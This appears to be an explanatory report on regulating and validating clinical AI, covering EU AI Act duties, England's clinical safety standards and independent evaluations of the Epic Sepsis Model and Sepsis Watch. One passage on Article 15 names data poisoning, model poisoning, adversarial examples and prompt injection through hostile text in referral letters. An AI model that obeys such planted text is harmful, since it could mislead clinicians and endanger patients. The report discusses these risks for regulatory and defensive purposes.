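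Article 9 requires the manufacturer to manage risks for as long as the product is in use. The manufacturer must identify and estimate known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The estimate must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. For example, a nurse might treat the absence of a warning from a sepsis alarm as proof that a patient is well. The manufacturer must also test the system against measures and thresholds that it chose beforehand, though the article does not set the thresholds. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, proposes criteria for matching the strictness of such controls to the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

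Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. It also explicitly requires that they can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not prevent the bias, and only a test with real users can show whether a particular screen design helps.

The first paragraph of the European Union's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, so an excellent accuracy score addresses only one of three requirements. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must also declare the level of accuracy and the measures used to assess it. The Act sets no minimum level and does not prescribe a measure, so a company could declare the 89.5% of the earlier hypothetical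 alarm, which is worse than never alerting. It would be up to the notified body to challenge whether that level is "appropriate".

The Act uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a missing blood test or two systems that record weight in different units. It covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. The Act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err). A robustness report prepared for Article 15 might therefore contain no adversarial robustness testing. The compliance checklist *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists robustness tests, documentation of accuracy and error rates, and cybersecurity as separate items.

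Prompt injection is not on the list of attacks, although hostile text in a referral letter fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake. The duty to counter each attack applies only "where appropriate", which another law firm, Lewis Silkin, reads as an element of proportionality. Even so, the article goes further than the FDA's special controls for sepsis software, which do not require adversarial testing. Harm to patients comes under Article 9, so an assessor needs both articles to cover all three kinds of test.

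### When the duties reach medical devices

These articles will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2, 2028. The original AI Act set the date at August 2, 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026 because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms the new date. Accounts of the Omnibus also mention December 2, 2027, which is the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education.

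Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses the grace period for products already on sale by the new date. The duties apply to these products only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using a sepsis score in 2030 that nobody has tested against Article 15.

Lawmakers have also argued over whether the Act should apply directly to devices. The Commission's December 2025 reform would have moved device law from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The high-risk requirements would then have applied to devices only where a further Commission act required it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament backed the move in March 2026, Medical Device Network reports. The Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements.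 According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the Council's position prevailed in the May 2026 deal on the Omnibus, and devices stayed in Section A.

The Omnibus gave the Commission power to limit individual AI Act duties where device law already provides equivalent protection. Risk management is an obvious candidate, since the MDR requires it too. On December 3, 2026, as part of Parliament's work on the MDR reform, its health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that the two laws duplicate and to ask the Commission for rules adapted to AI devices. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, the committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations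 with the Council. The August 2028 date is law, but the duties could change before then.

The Omnibus lets existing notified bodies for medical devices assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties for high-risk AI begin, so a notified body that wants to continue will need a designation under the AI Act.

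### England's two standards

In England a manufacturer must follow DCB0129, a clinical risk management standard, and an organization that deploys its product must follow DCB0160. Both are legal requirements under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They apply to any product that provides electronic information for health or social care, whether or not it is a medical device, so a risk calculator outside device law still needs a safety assessment.

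*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two standards work together. The manufacturer assesses its product once, and every buyer can use that assessment. Each hospital must then assess the product in its own setting, because risks depend on local staffing, connected systems and working habits. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, carries out each assessment. National Health Service (NHS) organizations must not buy a product without the manufacturer's assessment or switch it on before completing their own.

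The officer's main working document is the hazard log, a list of ways the product could contribute to harm, with the causes, controls and remaining risk for each. The clinical safety case report uses this evidence to argue that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry used safety cases first, and railways and the military adopted them later. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this approach with one based on compliance, in which a product counts as safe if its maker has followed the specified technical standards. The author of a safety case has to show that the relevant risks have been understood and dealt with.

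### One hazard in the log

Consider an invented hospital whose prescribing software searches old letters for drug allergies and warns the doctor who orders an unsuitable drug. Doctors there order penicillin 10,000 times a year. In 200 of those orders, the patient has a penicillin allergy that appears only in an old letter. The hazard is that a patient receives penicillin despite a known allergy, and the worst likely result is a fatal reaction. The log might contain these rows:

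| Cause | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software overlooks the allergy in the letter | A pharmacist checks the order, and a nurse asks the patient before the first dose | The software's sensitivity on the hospital's own letters; audits of both checks |
| Letters stop reaching the software | The screen shows that the allergy search is unavailable | A trial in which staff disconnect the feed |
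| The doctor dismisses a correct warning | The doctor must enter a reason before the order goes through | A review of dismissed warnings |
| The letter omits a reaction that the patient remembers | Staff ask every patient about allergies on admission | An audit of admission notes |

Accuracy testing contributes only to the first row. Suppose the software finds 95% of the allergies and gives a false warning on 1% of the other orders. Its accuracy is 98.9%, but the safety officer needs its sensitivity of 95%, which implies ten missed allergies a year. If the pharmacist catches eight of those and the nurse catches one of the other two, one patient a year receives a drug they are allergic to.

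The officer then rates the risk on a matrix of severity against likelihood. The example matrix in NHS guidance has five levels of each and gives ratings from 1 to 5. One patient's death counts as "major" severity. The controls make a reaction rarer but no milder, so the severity stays "major". At that severity, a medium or low likelihood gives a rating of 3 and a very low likelihood gives 2. A rating of 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. Officers might disagree about whether one dose in 10,000 orders is "low" or "very low", and their choice affects whether the hospital has to look for more controls.

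The estimate of one patient a year also assumes that the pharmacist checks independently. If the pharmacist relies on the software and catches only two of the ten missed allergies, and the nurse still catches half of the rest, four patients receive the drug, even though the software's accuracy is unchanged. If the letter feed were interrupted for a week, about four patients with allergies would go unflagged, nearly as many as the software misses through its own errors in five months.

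A large failure of this kind occurred in England with QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease. One supplier's system mapped medical codes incorrectly, which put patients in the wrong risk category. Oskrochi and colleagues report that the problem lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Testing the QRISK2 formula on correctly coded data could not have revealed these errors.

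### Compliance and quality

A hazard log has an advantage over a file of test results because it shows what each piece of evidence is for and which causes of a hazard have no evidence. That advantage depends on somebody thinking of the hazard and on hospitals doing the work.

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in England, and 204 replied. Those that could give a total reported 14,747 deployments of digital products, counting a product once for each organization that used it. Among deployments with usable data, 17.3% had both safety case reports, 13.3% had one and 70.1% had none. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organizations answered each question.) Thirteen organizations had both reports for every product they used, and 16 had no reports for any product.

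The paper's headline figure of more than 10,000 unassured deployments is an extrapolation, since organizations reported 5,982. The survey also covered all health IT, including clerical systems, and gave no separate rate for decision support. Organizations counted systems differently too. Some trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals and other services) reported three, and others more than 1,000. In individual replies, James Paget University Hospitals listed 352 systems, 18 of them with both reports, while Central London Community Healthcare's *FOI/25/360* (2025) gives 32 out of 48. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) had no validated data to answer with.

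Whether a product has a report does not prove whether it is safe. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that serious faults can stay hidden for years, and the QRISK2 case is evidence for their view. The survey did not assess the quality of the reports, and the researchers describe organizations that barely adapted a template, copied another organization's report or failed to update their own after a change. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, and the standards do not define a good safety case or provide for audits.

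Staff time is short too. A follow-up study from August 2026, reported in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers. The first survey found an average of 107 systems per trust, which would give each officer roughly 80. This ratio probably overstates the time available for each system, because most officers have other duties. No authority routinely monitors or enforces compliance, and the researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, to take on the role.

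NHS England was reviewing both standards, partly because of AI, when the first survey appeared in October 2025, and they were still in force at the time of the follow-up. In 2024 the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, launched the AI Airlock, a program in which companies and regulators work out what evidence AI devices need. In 2025 the agency set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care. Great Britain still applies device rules that predate the MDR. Those rules let a manufacturer place much decision-support software in class I and certify it without a notified body. For those products, a hospital's DCB0160 assessment may be the first safety review by anyone other than the manufacturer.

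## The Epic Sepsis Model and its many scores

The Epic Sepsis Model is a risk score built into Epic Systems' electronic health record, which many US hospitals use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Epic released it in 2018, six years before the FDA authorized its first AI sepsis tool, so hospitals adopted it without the agency's review. Independent researchers have since reported AUROCs for it ranging from 0.47 to 0.94. Part of that range reflects an improved second version, and much of the rest depends on how the researchers defined sepsis, which predictions they kept, and whether they counted hospital stays or single predictions.

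### From score to alert

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies facts about the patient, such as age, pulse, laboratory results and medications, by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a score. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in its training data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes.

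Two county emergency departments in Houston set the alert threshold at 6, as Epic recommended. A pop-up then interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient who scored 6 or higher (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

The model spread quickly. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it in 2021. Epic (2019) promoted it with the example of Lee Health in Florida, which had reduced mortality by 20% since 2015 by treating early sepsis sooner. This is weak evidence for the model because the comparison begins three years before the model's release and has no control group. Lee Health also gave its staff a detailed treatment checklist, which could have saved lives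 without any prediction.

### The 2021 Michigan validation

Wong and his colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. They described their study as the first independent validation. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At a threshold of 6, their published figures imply these counts:

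| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays, including 33% of those with sepsis. Of its alerts, 12% were right, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

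The researchers also asked how much the model would have added to ordinary care. Of the 843 stays it correctly flagged, only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Including false alarms, the model flagged 38 stays for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and that a higher one would have reduced the false alarms. This is true, but with a higher threshold the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The change would not have affected the AUROC, which covers every threshold. A 2023 comparison with older sepsis scores showed the same trade-off. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* reports that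 Epic's model was more accurate than the others at its highest thresholds, but missed a larger share of true cases and gave later warnings.

### What counts as sepsis

The disagreement about definitions is harder to settle because no single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to infer it from records. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explained that Epic had identified cases by billing codes and set onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used either surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a diagnosis code backed by physical signs of inflammation and organ damage. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the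 one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

Dutta and colleagues measured how much a definition can matter. They ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of Massachusetts hospitals, and compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |
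| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 even though the patients and predictions were the same. In the Michigan dispute, the gap between Epic's range and the independent result was 0.13 to 0.20. A different definition could plausibly explain a good part of that gap, but the Massachusetts figures come from another version of the model, so they can't be used to measure how much.

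The sepsis definition with the highest AUROC also didn't have the most reliable alerts. At every threshold, an alert was more likely to be right under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1, partly because more than twice as many patients count as septic under Sepsis-3.

Sepsis-3 has a timing problem too. It requires both organ damage and a suspected infection, and researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Seven hours may be too high, because clinicians reading cases for a sepsis survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than they would be on a busy ward. But if the clinicians are even roughly right, an alert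 two hours before the official onset may come several hours after a doctor should have started treatment.

### Clinicians' orders in the score

A model can also appear to predict sepsis because its inputs include what doctors have already done. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m., orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics at 2:30. Version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotics as a predictor, so the patient's score rises at 2:45. At 6 p.m. the patient's kidneys begin to fail and the record meets the definition of sepsis. A researcher who looks only at the official onset will credit the model with a warning more than three hours in advance, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

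*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this leak with 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, close to the earlier result. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, after also excluding predictions made once clinicians had recognized the sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives an intermediate figure of 53% for predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

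Leakage may not explain the whole drop. A fever and falling blood pressure at 2 p.m. might raise the score and alarm the doctor at the same moment, and the stricter test gives the model no credit for being as quick as the doctor. But the test does measure what matters to a hospital in practice, whether the alarm adds to what its staff already know, and on these figures version 1's did not.

Epic told Becker's that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published positive effects on patient outcomes. An AUROC cannot rule out such effects, because a pop-up could help by prompting a distracted doctor to act on a suspicion or by putting the right orders one click away. But the benefit would then come from the reminder, and a hospital might get much the same benefit from a simpler one.

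The Houston study supports the Michigan findings. Among 145,885 emergency encounters in 2023, half of the correct alerts appeared only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Sensitivity was 41.5% when an alert at any point in the visit counted, but 14.7% when sepsis had to follow within six hours. Even the lower figure is an overestimate, because the calculation counted 1,703 patients whose sepsis fell outside the six-hour window as not having sepsis. With those patients included, about 10% of patients with sepsis had a timely alert.

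### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it.

Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 validation, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model locally. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score where the model detected 60% of its sepsis cases.

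| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Score that finds 60% of cases | Positive predictive value | Patients with sepsis excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

These AUROCs are much higher than those for version 1, and leakage inflated them only slightly. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Among correctly flagged patients, the median lead over clinicians was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. Results in Massachusetts were more mixed: under Sepsis-3, the AUROC changed little when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions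 made before cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order.

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. The threshold that found 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

The last column of the table shows another weakness. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care unless the patient already has a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed nearly a third of patients with sepsis. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. The loss may matter less than it seems, since many patients who meet the criteria within an hour of arrival are probably obviously ill already.

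All four hospital systems were also showing the alerts to clinicians during the study, which could have made the model look better. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help to confirm the case. A large distortion is unlikely, because all four systems had already used alerts from version 1, and Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2. The silent trial in Massachusetts gives better evidence on this point because clinicians did not see the alerts, and its AUROC of 0.89 under the same definition falls within the range.

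Staff at these hospitals would still face many false alarms. At the 60% threshold, Michigan's figures imply that the model flagged about 52 new patients a day over the four-month study, of whom about seven later developed sepsis. That count includes each patient once, however many times their score passed the threshold.

### Counting stays or counting predictions

Because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays for a day has 96 scores. Calculating an AUROC requires one score and one yes-or-no outcome for each item ranked, so researchers have to choose what counts as an item.

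In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the model silently, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston. When they evaluated one score per hospitalization, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each true one. When they evaluated the repeated predictions made through each stay, the weighted average AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

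An invented patient shows how this happens. He arrives at midnight with a chest infection and meets the criteria for sepsis exactly 24 hours later. For simplicity, the model scores him once an hour, from 1 a.m. to 11 p.m. His score is above the threshold only at 1, 2 and 3 a.m. and at 10 and 11 p.m.

To evaluate the whole stay, the researcher takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis onset. That score is above the threshold, so the patient counts as one success. The three early alerts fall outside the eight hours and are not counted.

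To score each prediction, the researcher checks whether sepsis began within eight hours after it. The alerts at 10 and 11 p.m. are correct. The three early alerts are false, because sepsis was still more than 20 hours away. The six scores from 4 to 9 p.m. are misses, because sepsis began within eight hours and the model gave no warning. The other 12 scores are correctly low. This method therefore counts nine errors in what was previously one perfect result.

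Patients without sepsis also affect the result. If such a patient's score remains above the threshold for ten hours, the stay-level count records one false alarm and the hourly count records ten. A longer stay also makes at least one false alarm more likely, because the patient receives more scores and any of them could pass the threshold. If each score had an independent 1% chance of passing the threshold by accident, a patient with 20 scores would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a patient with 400 scores would have a 98% chance. Real scores from the same patient resemble each other, so the effect is weaker. In the Boston study, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them.

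Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the stay-level AUROC is biased upwards and doesn't correspond to any coherent clinical decision. It measures sensitivity over the eight hours before sepsis onset but specificity over a whole stay. It also uses the time of onset, which clinicians don't know when an alert appears, to choose which scores to keep.

The change of unit probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 0.62. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour window, and obtained AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Both groups had retrained the model locally, which may have helped. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so they compared only patients who had been in the hospital equally long. Pooling all hours can raise the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores to new arrivals.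 In Boston, 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours, so recent arrival itself helps predict sepsis, but it doesn't help a nurse choose between two patients who arrived together.

The direction of the effect also depends on the setting. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUROC was about 0.67 whether the researchers used each patient's peak score or scored continuously, but 0.61 for a single prediction at a fixed time before onset. The peak-score AUROC rose when they shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the time that patients with sepsis had before onset. Long stays had apparently been giving patients without sepsis high peak scores, while the short emergency visits in Boston had the opposite effect.

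The four-system study and the Boston study found similar proportions of true alerts, although their AUROCs are far apart. In the four-system study, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. In the Boston study, one alert in 25 was true.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts silence the later ones that would have come just before sepsis. If the invented patient had triggered a false alert at 3 p.m., an eight-hour mute would have hidden the alert at 10 p.m. The simulation may overstate the problem on real wards, where a nurse who checked the patient at 3 p.m. might keep a closer watch that evening. But it does show that a muting rule needs its own test, even though it looks like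 a minor display setting.

Whether to count stays or alerts depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. Counting stays is reasonable if the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay. If a nurse is supposed to go to the bedside immediately after each alert, the hospital should count alerts.

### The patients a hospital treats

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent tests of several Epic tools. Version 1 of the sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, which lies entirely below Epic's range. The shortfall varied by product. Epic's score for general deterioration had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with the 0.80 that the company's own figures imply, while its end-of-life score had 0.76, compared with 0.89.

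The sepsis average has a narrow base, since nine of its 11 results come from one network of hospitals and the other two from Michigan. The review also excluded studies that reported no AUROC, and it does not include the Houston study, which found zero minutes' warning.

The variation between hospitals is more useful than the average. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 among the nine networked hospitals, and the researchers attributed 99.7% of the variation in the sepsis results to real differences between sites and studies rather than chance. The hospital with an AUROC of 0.54 recorded sepsis in 12.0% of encounters, while one of the two with 0.72 recorded it in 4.0%. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. One explanation is that very ill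 patients have abnormal pulse rates and blood tests for many reasons, so sepsis stands out less.

The Massachusetts study shows the same effect inside one hospital group. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3 across all encounters, but 68% of those patients went home from the emergency department. Someone with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below someone with sepsis, and thousands of such comparisons raise the AUROC. Among the 43,247 patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. This second figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants the alarm for its wards.

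### Deciding whether to use the alarm

The nine-hospital study suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where they rank patients better. Net benefit, which weighs true alerts against false ones, leads to a different conclusion. For the invented hospital with 10,000 stays, it was about 0.029 at a threshold risk *p* of 10%, which means accepting up to nine false alarms for each case found.

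The same calculation for version 2, using the 60% thresholds, gives about 0.026 at Oregon, 0.014 at Emory, and 0.006 at both Michigan and MetroHealth. The alarm is about equally useful per patient at Michigan and MetroHealth, even though MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four and Michigan the worst. Sepsis is so rare at MetroHealth that even a perfect alarm would score only about 0.018 there. These figures are for the threshold the researchers used for comparison, and either hospital might do better with a different one.

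By this formula, net benefit is above zero only when the positive predictive value is higher than *p*. In the 2021 Michigan study, 12% of alerts were right, so version 1 had a slightly positive net benefit of 0.004 at *p* = 10%. If only the 183 patients without prompt antibiotics count as useful finds, and every other alert counts as a false alarm, net benefit falls to −0.015. In the Boston study, alerts were right 14.5% of the time per stay and 4% of the time per prediction, so at the same *p* net benefit is positive per stay but negative per prediction. The exchange rate should change with the unit, however, because dismissing a fifth pop-up about the same patient takes less time than examining a new patient. A hospital therefore has to decide what staff must do in response to an alert before it can decide how many false alerts are acceptable.

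An AUROC can support the narrower decision of choosing between two models, if both are tested on the same patients with the same sepsis definition and unit of analysis. Wong and colleagues compared versions 1 and 2 this way at the four health systems. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. A hospital that already runs version 1 therefore has a good reason to test version 2 on its own patients, though the study did not measure whether either version saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1.

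## How hospitals check a tool before and after switching it on

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model ranked patients far better at some hospitals than at others, so a hospital that buys a prediction tool has good reason to test it on its own patients. Federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI, Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). England's DCB0160 standard requires hospitals to assess each product before use. US hospitals mostly set their own procedures, but careful ones go through roughly the same stages.

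Sepsis Watch illustrates those stages. Duke Health, an academic system in North Carolina, built it to warn of sepsis in emergency departments, and researchers later tested it at Summa Health, a community system in Ohio.

### Intake and vendor disclosure

A hospital committee usually begins with a request from a department that wants the tool. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, told buyers in November 2026 to ask first whether a product solves a problem their staff have. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he also advised them to find out which other hospitals use it, whether those hospitals are comparable to their own, and which patients the developer's data represented.

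The committee then assigns a risk tier, which determines how much testing the tool needs. A forecast of missed appointments might need only a short review, because a wrong prediction wastes an appointment slot. A sepsis alarm belongs in the top tier, because a patient can die if it misses a case and staff have little time to question its output. The committee also has to find out which rules apply. Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, says in Federal News Network's *A lot of health AI isn’t where you think it is* (2026) that different bodies may regulate the same AI depending on where a hospital uses it.

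The committee gets some of the facts it needs from disclosures required by a federal rule, HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health records, finalized the rule in December 2023. According to UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, vendors of certified records must disclose 31 "source attributes" for the predictive AI they develop to support clinical decisions. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, the data used to build it and how well it performed in tests. UC San Diego says the attributes have helped it screen models.

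The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum performance. It also covers vendors of certified electronic health records, not every company that sells a prediction model. UC San Diego wants basic transparency requirements for AI companies generally. Sepsis Watch, for example, came from Duke's health system, so a hospital that adopted it would have to ask Duke for the information that the rule requires vendors to disclose.

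In December 2025 ONC proposed removing the source-attribute requirement as part of wider cuts to its certification rules. The American Hospital Association's reply to a government request for information on AI lists the transparency requirements among existing federal safeguards. Congress may also change ONC's role. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy that would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which under ONC. Comments closed on December 1, 2026. A hospital can protect itself against either change by writing the disclosures into its purchase contract, although a small buyer has less power to insist on them.

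### Summa's test on past records

The next stage is local validation on the hospital's past records, which Duke first did for itself. According to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, the developers trained and internally tested a deep-learning model on 42,979 encounters from October 2014 to December 2015. They then tested it on 39,786 encounters from March to August 2018. They left a gap of more than two years because hospitals change their tests, treatments and recording habits, and a model can fit the habits of one period.

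Testing the model on a later period at the same hospital does not show whether it works elsewhere. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 205,005 encounters from 101,584 patients at Summa's emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites.

They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. This area is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. A useless tool scores about the same as the share of patients who have the condition, so the score falls as the condition gets rarer. At Summa the area ranged from 0.177 to 0.252, so on average between one in six and one in four flags were correct, even though the tool ranked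 patients very well.

Valan and colleagues fairly conclude that performance was strong, but their claim that it varied little is generous. At the weakest site, the AUROC was 0.906, which means that the tool wrongly ranked about 9% of pairs made up of one case with sepsis and one without. At the strongest site, the AUROC was 0.960 and the error rate was 4%, less than half as high. The area under the precision-recall curve also differed by about 40% from lowest to highest, although differences in how common sepsis was could account for some of that.

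Sepsis Watch's AUROCs are mostly higher than those of Epic's second version at four health systems, but this does not show that Sepsis Watch is the better tool, because an AUROC depends heavily on the patients and the definition of sepsis. Duke built the model with a definition that required an order for a blood culture, so the outcome it learned to predict depended partly on a doctor's suspicion.

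The Summa study used external patients but was not fully independent, because Duke researchers took part. Even so, few sepsis models have had a comparable test. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, reports that strong results across several health systems are uncommon. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) found that most of the evidence on such models is retrospective and that results vary with care setting and test design. They warn against relying on a single pooled figure, which is another reason to test locally.

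### What 40 cases can show

Summa had plenty of data. Even if only 1% of its encounters involved sepsis, that would be about 2,000 cases. A small hospital might admit 2,000 patients in a year and see 40 cases. Suppose it runs an alarm on a year of records and the alarm finds 32 of the 40, a sensitivity of 80%. The usual approximation for the margin of error, where *p* is the measured sensitivity and *n* the number of cases, is:

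margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40) = 0.124

That is about 12 percentage points either way. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 90%. The alarm might miss one case in ten or more than one in three. The same method gives these intervals for other numbers of cases:

| Cases | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Time needed at 40 cases a year |
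|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 3 months |
| 40 | 32 | 65% to 90% | 1 year |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% | just over 6 years |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% | 25 years |

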